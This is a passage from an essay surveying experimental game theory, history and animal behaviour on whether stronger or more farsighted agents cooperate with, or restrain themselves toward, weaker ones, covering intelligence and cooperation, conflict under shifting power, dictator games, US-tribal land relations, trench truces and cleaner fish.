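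*Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) gives the fullest account. On the first day, students took a Raven test, in which they choose the missing piece of a visual pattern. Two days later, those who had scored above the median played repeated games with each other, and the rest played in a separate session. The researchers did not tell the students the basis for the grouping, and almost nobody guessed it. In the prisoner's dilemma, g was about 0.09, ℓ was about 0.57 and δ was 0.75, so the temptation to defect was small and the horizon fairly long.

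The groups cooperated at similar rates for the first five games. After that, the higher-scoring groups reached 80% to 90% cooperation, while the lower-scoring groups stayed at about 40%. In the smaller 2015 sample, Proto and colleagues estimated that about a third of players in both groups started out always defecting. By the last five games, the estimated share had risen to just over half in the lower-scoring groups and fallen to nearly zero in the higher-scoring ones.

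Much of the gap came from students in the lower-scoring groups who defected immediately after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. To check the explanation, they had other students play two games in which abandoning a successful pattern brings no immediate gain. The groups kept to the pattern about equally well. Intelligence made a difference when players had to give up something now to avoid losing more later, as we would expect from Hall's argument about foresight.

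With the same payoffs and δ = 0.5, cooperation was similarly low in higher- and lower-scoring groups, except in one higher-scoring session where it increased. This suggests that more intelligent students did not simply like cooperating. Mutual cooperation was still an equilibrium, since these payoffs require a δ of only 0.08, but players needed more confidence in their partners. The required confidence rises from about 16% at δ = 0.75 to 38% at δ = 0.5. Most of the higher-scoring groups failed to reach an equilibrium that would have been better for all their members.

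Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) separated errors from distrust by telling people that their opponent was a program using grim trigger, so they knew how it would respond. Players cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue, but some cooperated after they had already defected, which is pointless because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. People who scored higher on a measure of cognition made this mistake less often.

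### Mixing the groups

People seldom deal only with others of their own ability. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports an experiment in which 214 students in Heidelberg played the same game at δ = 0.75, some in groups sorted by intelligence score and some in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, students in the lower-scoring groups cooperated about 22% less often than those in mixed groups, and students in the higher-scoring groups about 10% more often. In later games the higher-scoring and mixed groups no longer differed significantly, but the lower-scoring groups still cooperated less. Mixing raised average earnings, but the more intelligent students earned less than they would have among themselves.

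The lower-scoring groups in Heidelberg became more cooperative with practice, unlike those in Warwick. However, they improved more slowly than the higher-scoring groups and never quite reached full cooperation. Less intelligent players may therefore need more time, or better partners, to learn to cooperate.

In the mixed groups, more intelligent students were less likely to cooperate after a partner's one-sided defection than when they played among themselves. Proto and colleagues attribute this to how often people fail to carry out their chosen strategy, which they estimate at 2% to 10% of the time on average. Two players who each slip in 2% of rounds have an 85% chance of getting through four rounds without a mistake, compared with 43% if each slips in 10% of rounds. In Proto and colleagues' model, more frequent slips lead players towards harsher strategies, particularly constant defection.

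Other experiments have found the opposite when the mistakes are nobody's fault. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Dreber had a computer change some of the players' moves at random, and players who knew this became more forgiving. Proto and colleagues suggest that players may think punishment is worthwhile only if it could make the other player more careful.

### Knowing who is cleverer

In the mixed groups, students could judge a partner's ability only from the partner's moves. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, showed some students their own score on a line and a narrow range containing their partner's score. Others played without this information. The 100 students in the prisoner's dilemma again played with the payoffs and δ that usually produce high cooperation.

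Students who knew that their partner had a lower score were about 12 percentage points less likely to start by cooperating than higher scorers who did not know. The larger the difference in scores, the less they cooperated. Lower-scoring students may also have become more cautious, but the evidence for this is weak. The lower scorers lost money because they more often cooperated with someone who defected, while the higher scorers earned about the same as without the information.

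This complicates the claim that capable agents cooperate reliably. The students who were best at sustaining cooperation with their equals were less willing to try it with people they believed to be less able. They had no selfish reason to exploit these partners, who could retaliate as effectively as anyone else. Lambrecht and colleagues suggest that the students doubted whether their partners would understand the game. That doubt may have been partly justified, since lower-scoring players often made mistakes in the earlier experiments, but it can also lead an able agent to lose a good partner without meaning any harm.

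Lambrecht and colleagues also used a game closer to Fearon's bargaining problem. Two players get something only if they settle on the same one of two outcomes. Each prefers a different outcome, which pays them 48, while the other pays them 25. In a repeated game, the fair solution is to take turns. When students knew the scores, the more intelligent player in a pair insisted on their preferred outcome more often, but did not get it more often. The pairs disagreed more often, and the less intelligent players got their preferred outcome less often. When the researchers cut the smaller payoff from 25 to 12, knowing the scores no longer disrupted coordination significantly. Lambrecht and colleagues think that the less intelligent players then had too much to lose by giving in, which discouraged the others from insisting.

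### Personal patience

A random stopping rule controls how long a repeated game is expected to last, but people also differ in how much they care about later payoffs. Researchers can measure each person's patience, for example by offering a choice between a smaller payment now and a larger one later, and test whether patient people cooperate more. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe one such study, in which Davis and colleagues (2016) found no correlation between patience and cooperation.

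That result counts less against the theory than it seems to, because the rounds in these games are seconds apart and players usually collect all their winnings at the end of the session. Someone who would heavily discount a payment due next year has no reason to discount one due in forty minutes. For this reason, Dal Bó ignored personal impatience when designing the 2005 experiment. A good test would need rounds separated by weeks or months, with payment after each.

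Patience might also help explain the results on intelligence. In the 2015 paper, Proto and colleagues cite evidence that people with higher test scores tend to be more patient, and suggest that they may cooperate because they are more forward-looking. That is plausible, but the short delays are a problem for this explanation too, unless the relevant trait is the self-control to pass up an immediate gain. Conscientiousness, the personality trait closest to that kind of self-control, had only a temporary effect on cooperation when Proto and colleagues sorted students by it instead of by intelligence.

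### Small stakes and equal partners

The repeated games in these experiments were short. They lasted about three rounds on average in the pooled data, and even the highest δ, 0.95, gives an average of only 20 rounds. The stakes were also small. With one of Dal Bó's sets of payoffs, a student who trusted a defector lost 12.5 cents. With larger sums, people might take more care or be less willing to risk trusting a stranger.

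The range of ability was also narrow. Nearly all the participants were university students, and the lower-scoring students in Heidelberg had IQs of 76 to 106, compared with 102 to 127 for the others. The difference between the groups was enough to affect how often they made mistakes, but everyone could understand the game and recognise a defection. The experiments therefore did not test how someone would treat a partner who could do neither.

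More importantly, greater intelligence did not give players more power. When Proto and colleagues had stronger and weaker reasoners play together in Warwick, the stronger ones earned more at first, but the difference shrank as the weaker ones learned to cooperate. Without anything like the mill owner's machines, the stronger players could not have kept the gains for themselves by threatening to stop cooperating, because both players had the same payoffs and would have lost the same amount.

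## Laboratory experiments with unequal or shifting power

Experimenters can set rules that make one player stronger than another and determine what the loser of a fight has left. Researchers have used these rules to test whether people with a longer future fight more when power is shifting or when weapons are expensive. Others have removed one player's ability to retaliate and measured how much the other player still shares.

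### A rival who is about to grow stronger

Powell's declining state fights because its rival cannot credibly promise to be moderate later. *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley 2011) turned a similar model of Fearon's into a game for students. In every round, a rising player proposes how to split 1 point with a declining player. If the declining player accepts, each takes their share and they go on to the next round. If the declining player refuses, each loses c points, and a lottery gives one of them the whole point in that round and every later one. The rising player wins the lottery with probability p₁ in the first round and a higher probability, p₂, from the second round on.

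By fighting in the second round or later, the declining player would get (1 − p₂)/(1 − δ) − c on average. The rising player has no reason to offer more than that, so the declining player can expect 1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ) a round. In the first round, the rising player can offer at most the whole point. The declining player therefore fights immediately, whatever the offer, if

(1 − p₁)/(1 − δ) − c > 1 + δ[1 − p₂ − c(1 − δ)]/(1 − δ).

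Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

A higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right, so a longer future makes a fight more likely. Tingley set p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.7 and c = 0.2, and compared two values of δ:

| | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| δp₂ − p₁ | −0.09 | 0.19 |
| c(1 − δ)² | 0.098 | 0.018 |
| Declining player's payoff from fighting immediately | 0.80 | 2.13 |
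| Declining player's payoff from taking the whole first point | 1.07 | 1.56 |
| Prediction | Peace | Fight |

With these numbers, the prediction changes from peace to fighting at δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.3, the rising player can keep the peace by offering about 0.73 in the first round. At δ = 0.7, even offering the whole point is too little. If they fight, the two players lose 0.4 between them and the prize stays the same. The prediction of a fight also depends on the rising player's advantage lasting. If the game could last only two rounds, the declining player would do better to accept the whole first point than to fight, even at δ = 0.7.

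Tingley recruited 72 students and assigned half to each value of δ. They played in sessions of 12, met each of the 11 others once, and then went through the whole series again. As in Dal Bó's experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. These are the shares of first-round offers that the declining players refused:

| First-round offer | First series, δ = 0.3 | First series, δ = 0.7 | Second series, δ = 0.3 | Second series, δ = 0.7 |
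|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 55% | 54% | 51% | 63% |
| 0.5 or more | 38% | 48% | 45% | 61% |
| 0.7 or more | 24% | 43% | 35% | 61% |

Across all offers, a longer future made no difference at first, but it raised the refusal rate by 12 percentage points once the students had some experience. This increase is weak evidence by itself (p = .08, one-tailed). The effect is much clearer for generous offers, which is where we should look for it, because in the model a declining player should refuse an offer well below 0.73 at either value of δ.

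The model also wrongly predicted no first-round fights at δ = 0.3, where about half of the offers led to one. This was partly because the rising players offered only 0.56 on average in the first series and 0.63 in the second. Under the model, a declining player should refuse 0.63. But more than a third of the offers of 0.7 or above were also refused in the second series, and at δ = 0.7 the students accepted 39% of such offers, when under the model they should have accepted none. Something besides the shift in power caused many of these refusals, and a longer future added to them.

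Tingley also ran the δ = 0.7 version with students on a game theory course, some before and some after a lecture on how threats can sustain cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Those who had heard the lecture were about 9% more likely to refuse an offer, although the margin of error includes no difference. Any effect of experience or teaching in this game was towards more fighting, whereas students who played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a long future learned from experience to cooperate more.

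### Fighting to stop paying for weapons

Powell's other reason for war, the cost of staying armed, can apply even when power doesn't shift. McBride and Skaperdas (*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, 2014) tested it with two equal players who compete for 100 points a round. Each must spend 30 points a round on arms, so if they settle and split the prize, each is left with 20. If either chooses to fight, 30 points are destroyed and a coin toss decides the winner. The winner gets all 100 points in every later round and no longer has to arm, and the loser gets nothing.

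Let p be the chance of another round. Settling is worth 20/(1 − p). In the first round of a fight, the winner gets 100 − 30 − 30 = 40 and the loser gets −30, which averages 5. Each later round is worth 100 to the winner and 0 to the loser, an average of 50. Fighting is therefore worth 5 + 50p/(1 − p), and it is the better choice when

5 + 50p/(1 − p) > 20/(1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

The threshold is low because, by fighting, the two players lose 30 points once and save 60 points on arms in every later round. The same model predicts that if the players could choose how much to spend on arms, a longer future would make them spend more, making peace even more expensive. When a fight destroys half the prize, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending.

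McBride and Skaperdas had 72 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, choose between "split" and "flip", with no mention of war. Each student made one choice per partner, and peace required both partners to choose "split".

| Chance of another round | Settling is worth | Fighting is worth, on average | Students who chose to fight | Pairs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
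| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities of another round in a prisoner's dilemma at the same university, and cooperation rose as another round became more likely. In this experiment, the share of students who chose to settle fell from 73% to 37% and then 34%. Similar people responded to the same change in opposite ways because the games had different rules.

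Students who understood the game were more likely to behave as predicted. Afterwards, 52 of the 72 said that they had been more inclined to fight when the game was more likely to continue, and explained why. Two thirds of those 52 had fought more often at both longer horizons than in the one-round game, compared with a fifth of the other students. They may have come up with their explanations only after making their choices, but no other characteristic that McBride and Skaperdas recorded, such as sex or training in statistics, predicted behaviour as well as this one did.

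These fights may not be a failure of cooperation. At p = 0.75, each player's average payoff from fighting was nearly twice the payoff from settling, so two friends who pooled their winnings would also have fought. They would have earned even more by disarming and splitting the prize, for 200 each, but the rules didn't offer that choice. McBride and Skaperdas argue that threats could not sustain such an agreement anyway, because a player who loses drops out of the game and cannot punish the winner.

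In a working version of the paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009) apply the same reasoning to lawsuits. Winning in court would strengthen a firm's position in later disputes, while a private settlement would not, so a firm that expects many more disputes has more reason to go to trial. They also accept that if players can still punish each other after a fight, a peaceful equilibrium could exist alongside the violent one.

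The damage a fight does matters as much as the time horizon. In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight destroys the same amount however heavily armed the players are. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues had 108 George Mason University students buy up to five units of arms each and then choose between peace and conflict. Each round had a 0.75 chance of being followed by another. In one version, a fight permanently destroyed 10 of the 100 points the players were competing for. In the other, it destroyed 10 points for every unit of arms either player had bought.

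If each player buys two units, peace is worth 120 points to each. Fighting is worth 160 points on average in the first version but only 100 in the second, where heavy damage lasts and the winner gets 60 points a round instead of 90. Although the future was equally long in both versions, the students chose to fight 72% of the time in the first and 37.5% of the time in the second.

Cheap weapons even helped keep the peace in the second version. When Smith and colleagues tripled the price of arms, students bought about two units each instead of three and chose to fight more often, 55% of the time. Part of that rise may have come from a rule that rounded losses up to zero, which gave students less reason to avoid a gamble.

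### Sharing with someone who cannot refuse

In all of these experiments, the computer gave the winner everything, so no student had to decide how to treat a beaten rival. Two games isolate that decision. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse, so the first player decides who gets what.

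In the ultimatum game, the second player can leave the first with nothing by rejecting the offer. In the dictator game, the first player can keep the whole sum whatever the second does, and a dictator who cared only about money would do so.

Proposers in ultimatum games usually make fairly generous offers, which might show that they want to be fair or that they fear a refusal. *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments* (Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues, 1994) compared the ultimatum game with the dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse. If fairness alone explained the offers, proposers would give just as much in both games. With real money at stake, the results differed significantly, so fairness could not be the whole explanation.

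Fear could not be the whole explanation either. Bolton, Katok and Zwick (1998), in *Dictator game giving*, report that when Forsythe and colleagues let students divide $10 as they liked, 79% gave something to the other player and 20% gave half. The most common gift was $3. Students gave away similar proportions whether they had $5 or $10 to divide.

Engel's 2011 meta-analysis of dictator games found that 64% of dictators gave something and that the average gift was 28% of the money. Oosterbeek and colleagues' meta-analysis of ultimatum games found an average offer of 40%. By this rough comparison, weaker players are offered about 12 percentage points less when they can't refuse. The difference in what they take home is smaller, since the second players in ultimatum games refused about 16% of offers and then got nothing.

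FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, describes Zhang and Ortmann's 2014 check of Engel's analysis. They agreed with most of it, but found that the results depend a good deal on whether dictators can take money from the other player as well as give it. In experiments by John List and by Nicholas Bardsley, dictators gave less when they could also take. Powerful agents can usually take, so the standard dictator game may make them look kinder than they would be.

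Small changes in the setting can also have large effects. Bolton and colleagues describe a test by Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues in which not even the experimenter could tell who had given what. Two thirds of the dictators gave nothing, and fewer than 6% gave half. This suggests that many dictators in the ordinary game worry about what the experimenter thinks. But gifts fell to about the same level without this secrecy when dictators earned their position by doing well in a quiz and the instructions described the game as a sale. Bolton and colleagues found no effect of anonymity when they tested it directly, and concluded that differences in the written instructions were the likelier explanation.

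Bolton and Zwick studied the impunity game, in which the first player chooses between an equal and an unequal split of $4, and the second player can refuse their own share but cannot affect the first player's. In the last five of ten games, every first player chose the unequal split, even when it left the other with only 20 cents. In a version where a refusal left both with nothing, the first player chose the unequal split and the second accepted it in only 30% of games.

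Bolton and colleagues explain the difference between impunity and dictator games by how people budget. Their dictators decided how much to give out of all the money available in the session, rather than game by game. The unequal splits in the impunity game left the other players $1.80, $1.40, $1.00, $0.60 and $0.20, a total of $5 out of $20. That is close to what an ordinary dictator gives away, so the first players may have felt they had already given enough.

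People may each have a limit on how selfish they are willing to be overall, but such a limit would do little for any particular recipient. In dictator games, people who divided a gift among several recipients showed little tendency to treat them equally. A powerful person could therefore be satisfied with their own generosity while leaving someone with almost nothing.

### When a little power is worse than none

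Handgraaf and colleagues (2008), in *Less power or powerless?*, varied the balance of power in an ultimatum game. They found that offers fell as power shifted towards the person making them, but rose again when recipients had no power at all.

Proposers offer more to powerless recipients than to weak ones, apparently because they stop thinking of them as opponents. A proposer may want to beat a weak bargainer whose refusal would cost the proposer a dollar, but someone whose refusal would cost nothing is merely dependent. Handgraaf and colleagues found that completely powerless recipients evoked a feeling of social responsibility, which accounted for the higher offers. The recipients did not expect this and preferred more power to less, particularly when less meant none.

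The recipients would have been better off in this game without their last bit of power, but their preference for keeping it was still sensible. Being powerless helps recipients only if proposers feel responsible for them, and a threat works on proposers who don't. Recipients can't rely on that sense of responsibility, since second players in the impunity game were also unable to hurt the first players and received no extra generosity. Perhaps being able to refuse, even without effect, made that game feel like bargaining.

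Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, studied weaker players who have to act together. They divided 256 students in Finland into groups of four, each with one proposer and three responders. In each of 20 rounds, the proposer divided 100 points and could keep up to 70. The responders could then contribute points to a common pot, and the more they contributed, the better their chance of wiping out the proposer's share for that round. They lost whatever they contributed, so each responder was better off if the others contributed instead.

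Gordon and Puurtinen varied whether collective action was easy, medium, hard or impossible. Proposers divided the points more equally when it was easy or medium than when it was hard or impossible. They adjusted their offers as soon as they learned about the threat, before anybody had used it, which shows that a punishment can influence proposers with some foresight before they suffer it. When collective action was hard, responders also became more willing to accept unequal offers as the game went on. A threat that is hard to carry out may therefore become less effective over time, as people get used to their position.

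### Unequal power to punish

Many real relationships fall between an equal partnership and a dictatorship, because both sides can hurt each other but one can do so more easily. Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) studied this in *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, using a public-good game. Each group member can pay into a common account that benefits everyone. The group does best if everyone contributes, but each member gains by holding back. Members can then pay to reduce each other's earnings, and in some groups certain members could do more damage with the same payment.

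Groups with unequal power cooperated about as well as groups with equal power, once the researchers controlled for how effective punishment was on average. Strong members contributed about as much as weak ones, but they punished more often and earned more. Unequal power therefore affected who gained from cooperation more than how much groups cooperated.

Punishment was less useful between two players. In *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015) paired strong and weak punishers in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players who had defected were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated. If the partner also punished them, they were no more likely to cooperate, and were sometimes more likely to defect again and to retaliate.

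In an experiment by Bone and colleagues, weak players were more likely to retaliate against a strong partner than against an equal, although the researchers had reason to expect them to give in to strong players. Punishing can also leave strong players worse off. In many two-player games, players who pay to punish finish with less than those who don't, as Bone and colleagues (2016) point out in a follow-up paper.

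These results are encouraging about cooperation under unequal power, but the strong players still needed the weak ones. A weak player who could do little damage by punishing could still defect or stop contributing, and the strong player would then lose the benefits of cooperation. In dictator games, the dictators needed nothing from the recipients, and the recipients received less.

### Where the restraint comes from

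People share less when the threat is removed, but some sharing continues. Whether we can expect the same from other kinds of agents depends on why people keep sharing.

Each dollar that a dictator gives away costs a dollar, so someone who gave the other player's money a fixed weight relative to their own would keep all $10 if that weight were below 1 and give it all away if it were above 1. A fixed weight therefore can't explain the usual partial gifts. A person who gives $3 must care less about each further dollar the other player receives, or want to avoid feeling greedy. Such a person might be more generous when a small sacrifice would help somebody a great deal. In other ways the game makes generosity easy, because the sums are small, the dictator has usually done nothing to earn the money, and giving some of it away makes nobody poor.

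Restraint of this kind seems to develop as people grow up. Harbaugh, Krause and Liday (2003), in *Bargaining by Children*, had people aged 7 to 18 play ultimatum and dictator games. Younger children made and accepted smaller ultimatum offers. Harbaugh and colleagues attribute most of the change with age to different preferences about fairness, and little to greater bargaining skill. This fits Hume's view that being able to work out what serves you does not by itself make you care about others. The result leaves open whether the children learned fairness from other people or came to see reasons for it as they matured.

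Human history may partly explain the dictator's generosity. Gordon and Puurtinen describe the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's account of small societies whose members act together to restrain would-be rulers. They first mock anyone who boasts or refuses to share, and may go on to exclude or attack that person. People in such groups could rarely be sure of mistreating others safely. A general dislike of taking too much would have been useful there, and it could persist in a laboratory where nobody can retaliate. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation of human honour. If it is right, the dictator's generosity depends on a history of threats even when no threat remains, and an agent with a different history would need another source of restraint.

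We can learn less from these experiments about whether restraint would last over a long future. Dictator games usually last one round, and more rounds would give a selfish dictator no new reason to share. The students in McBride and Skaperdas's experiment had longer futures, and most of them chose to gamble on eliminating their rival, but the winners had no option to share the prize afterward. No student in these games held secure power over another person for years and had to keep deciding how to use it.

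## Evidence from history and from animals

In the nineteenth century, the United States gained a kind of lasting power over Native American tribes that no student had in those experiments. It mostly bought their land at first, but later often took it by force. *Raid or Trade?* (Anderson and McChesney, 1994) offers an economic explanation for the change.

### When settlers bought land and when they seized it

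In Anderson and McChesney's model, whether the two sides fight or bargain depends on the cost of each. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a piece of land is worth 100 to whichever side holds it, that settlers have a 60% chance of winning a war for it, and that war would cost them 30 and the tribe 20. Fighting is then worth 60 − 30 = 30 to the settlers and 40 − 20 = 20 to the tribe. The settlers will therefore pay up to 100 − 30 = 70 for the land, and the tribe will sell for 20 or more. Both sides would do better with any price between 20 and 70 than with war.

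If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 80%, they will pay at most 50 and the tribe will accept almost nothing. The gap between these is still 50, the amount a war would waste. So greater strength lowers the price, but doesn't by itself give the settlers a reason to fight.

War becomes more likely when bargaining is expensive or when someone else pays for the fighting. Suppose negotiating a sale costs the two sides 25 in total, perhaps because nobody is sure who has the right to sell. War would cost them 50, so they do better to negotiate. But if a distant government pays the settlers' share of that, war costs the two sides only 20, and they fight.

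The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* describes how Anderson and McChesney applied this to the frontier. Eastern tribes were mainly farmers whose land rights other tribes recognised, so buyers knew whom to pay. Plains tribes followed the bison, and their land claims were less clear. A standing army also made war less of a burden on settlers, who had fought for themselves or relied on militias. In a passage that Consortium News quotes, Anderson and McChesney add that such an army "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

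Their counts, reported in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, fit this account. Treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the army expanded in the Civil War, battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

The end of the treaties is weaker evidence than it looks, because the government went on making agreements with tribes under other names after Congress stopped making treaties with them in 1871. The US Army's list of Indian-war campaigns, *Named Campaigns*, also gives only partial support. Five of its 14 campaigns began in the 71 years before the Civil War and nine in the 24 years from 1867. But the army fought the Seminoles in three separate periods and the Creeks in two, all before the war. Counting each period separately gives totals of eight before the war and ten after.

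Critics also doubt that the standing army was the main cause. History News Network's *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010), a reply to a writer who had used the argument, points out that 100-day volunteers did much of the killing in the Sand Creek massacre of 1864. An army court of inquiry condemned the massacre. The Hoover Institution notes that settlements generally came before forts, and that professional soldiers more often than not blamed settlers for provoking violence. The army, the railways and the move onto the Plains all came within a few decades of each other, so simple counts cannot separate their effects.

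### Buying land under threat

In *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), the legal scholar Eric Kades calls the choice between raid and trade a "false dichotomy". He argues that the United States mixed purchase with bluff, fraud and threats to get tribal land as cheaply as possible. The Supreme Court helped in 1823 by ruling that only the government could buy land from tribes, which prevented buyers from bidding against each other. Settlers also weakened tribes by spreading disease and killing the game that the tribes lived on.

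American leaders openly compared the cost of fighting for Indian land with the cost of buying it. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that the land "can be had by purchase at less expense" than by war. He had good reason to think so, because in King Philip's War a century earlier, Plymouth Colony had lost one in twelve of its adult men, and the fighting had damaged or destroyed more than half of its towns. Washington's foresight gave him a reason to avoid war, but no reason to let the tribes keep their land.

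Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, model violence that comes before bargaining. Settlers choose how violent to be, the tribe chooses how much to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the tribe accepts it or fights. The settlers use violence to lower the price they will later have to pay. In the earlier example, harassment that raised the tribe's cost of war from 20 to 40 would reduce the lowest price it would accept from 20 to 0. A sale can therefore take place without violence and still depend on earlier force. They also find that outside activists who lower the cost of resistance reduce the violence and raise the price.

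The terms of the treaties got worse for the tribes over time. Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, describes using software to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and rank them by harshness. The treaties became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker, rather than in 1871, which historians had suggested as a turning point. The change came in the middle of the period when treaties far outnumbered battles. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concluded that the government used its military strength to lower the prices it paid.

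Relations were often better where Europeans needed Native Americans. Kades suggests that the French got on better with tribes than the British did because French traders relied on skilled Native American trappers, while British farmers wanted the land. He also cites the historian Richard White, who found that tribes and colonists around the Great Lakes accommodated each other while neither could win by force. That accommodation collapsed when the tribes lost the power to insist on it, which corresponds to a rise in the colonists' w in the earlier model.

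*Trade or raid* examines the Acadians, French settlers who lived beside the Mi'kmaq in what is now Atlantic Canada until 1755. Neither people had much of a state, and both made decisions by consensus. The paper argues that this made it hard for a few people to start a war that would benefit them and harm everyone else. This supports Anderson and McChesney's point about who bears the burden of fighting, though evidence from one unusual region can't rule out other explanations for the peace.

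### Truces in the trenches

During the First World War, opposing soldiers on the Western Front often avoided killing each other, against their generals' orders. Axelrod discusses these truces in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all 57 British divisions.

Axelrod treats the opposing battalions, 100 to 400 yards apart, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Killing enemy soldiers would help if a major battle came, but both battalions preferred quiet to constant mutual killing. They faced each other for long periods, so each could retaliate. Either side could easily have shelled the other's ration wagons, but then neither would have eaten. German snipers sometimes reminded the British of the danger by firing at a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it.

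Battalions changed places with their reserves about every eight days, which might have ended the truces, but departing soldiers explained the arrangement to their replacements. The shadow of the future therefore depended on these handovers as well as on how much each soldier cared about later weeks.

Soldiers often answered an attack with two or three of their own. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges usually died out, rather than escalating endlessly, because many shots missed. Suppose each harmful shot draws three in reply, of which one in four does harm. Each harmful shot then leads to 0.75 more on average, and a flare-up ends after about four harmful shots. If half the replies did harm, each harmful shot would lead to 1.5 more and the fighting would grow.

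The truces were weaker where power was less equal. Artillery crews were harder to hit than infantry, so they had less reason to hold their fire. Infantrymen tried to win the crews over with gifts of food and asked newly arrived artillery observers not to start trouble.

The generals were planning for the whole war and had even less reason to support the truces. Allied commanders believed that Germany would run out of men first, so even equal losses would bring victory closer. They eventually ordered frequent raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could not fake a raid as they could ordinary shooting, because a raid produced either prisoners or casualties. The raids provoked real retaliation, and the truces collapsed. In this case, the people planning furthest ahead did most to end cooperation, because they expected to gain from eventually defeating the other side.

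Some researchers reject Axelrod's interpretation. An article on the politics site Good Authority argues that trench warfare was not a prisoner's dilemma, a point it says the political scientist Joanne Gowa also made in 1986. A soldier who gained nothing by shooting, or who exposed himself to danger by doing it, would have had reason to hold his fire even if he never expected to face the same enemy again. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, adds that occasional attacks followed by controlled retaliation do not fit the usual picture of two sides playing tit for tat. But without fear of retaliation, it would be hard to explain why soldiers displayed their marksmanship or why the less exposed artillery was harder to restrain.

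The truces may also have changed what the soldiers wanted. When a German artillery salvo interrupted one truce, a soldier from Saxony climbed onto his parapet to apologise and said he hoped nobody was hurt. Axelrod sees the apology as a sign of real concern, not just an attempt to avoid retaliation. The raids later created an equally strong desire for revenge.

### Winners who limit their own power

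The cases so far suggest that strong parties restrain themselves only while others can hurt them or supply something they need. The best historical argument for farsighted restraint is the political scientist John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001). The book examines what the winners did after the major wars that ended in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and after the Cold War. Ikenberry argues that a farsighted winner uses its temporary advantage to build institutions that limit its own power. Weaker states are then more willing to join because they have less to fear, and the winner gets an order that still serves it after its lead fades.

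We can test how much this depends on the winner expecting to decline. Suppose that a winner gets 1 in every round if it binds itself. If it dominates instead, it gets 1.2 a round while its lead lasts and 0.2 afterwards, because the others then treat it as it treated them. If the lead has a probability f of ending after each round, the winner does better to bind itself when

f ≥ (1 − δ)/(4δ).

At δ = 0.9, a 3% chance of losing its lead in each round is enough to make the winner restrain itself, and for a more patient winner, at δ = 0.99, 0.3% is enough. But if this chance, f, is 0, domination brings 1.2 a round forever, and no amount of patience makes restraint worthwhile.

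The winner might also restrain itself because holding the others down takes resources. If this lowers its payoff from domination by 0.3 a round, to 0.9, the winner should bind itself even if its lead is permanent. So Ikenberry's argument can work without the winner expecting to decline, but only if domination takes resources or the winner needs willing partners.

The calculation also assumes that the institutions will still protect the winner once others are stronger. Those others would have to keep rules they could safely break, which is the commitment problem again with the roles reversed.

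The years after the Cold War are a partial test, because the United States had lost its main rival and needed allies less. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry argues that US alliances lasted because institutions bound their members together. But allies were still useful to the United States, and its leaders may have expected new rivals, so the alliances' survival does not show that institutions can restrain a state that would lose nothing by abandoning its allies. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller (2001) praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that bodies such as NATO and the World Trade Organization effectively limit the strongest state's power.

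Spirling's study of United States treaties with American Indian tribes is a more direct warning. He concludes that particular institutions make little difference to what the weaker side gets when the other side has overwhelming economic and military power. Ikenberry considers democracy important for making restraint believable, but the United States already had elections and courts when it imposed its harshest terms on the tribes. Its later allies could offer trade, bases and armies, while the tribes had mostly land that settlers wanted for themselves.

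### Cleaner fish and their clients

Cleaner fish are small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. The best-studied species, *Labroides dimidiatus*, prefers the client's protective mucus, and a cleaner cheats when it eats mucus instead of parasites.

According to *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, clients that can visit several cleaning stations usually swim away from a cleaner that cheats, while those with access to only one usually chase it. The biologist Redouan Bshary found in fieldwork that cleaners give priority to clients with a choice of stations and rarely cheat predators, which could eat them. As with the tribes and the French traders, clients do better when they can leave or retaliate.

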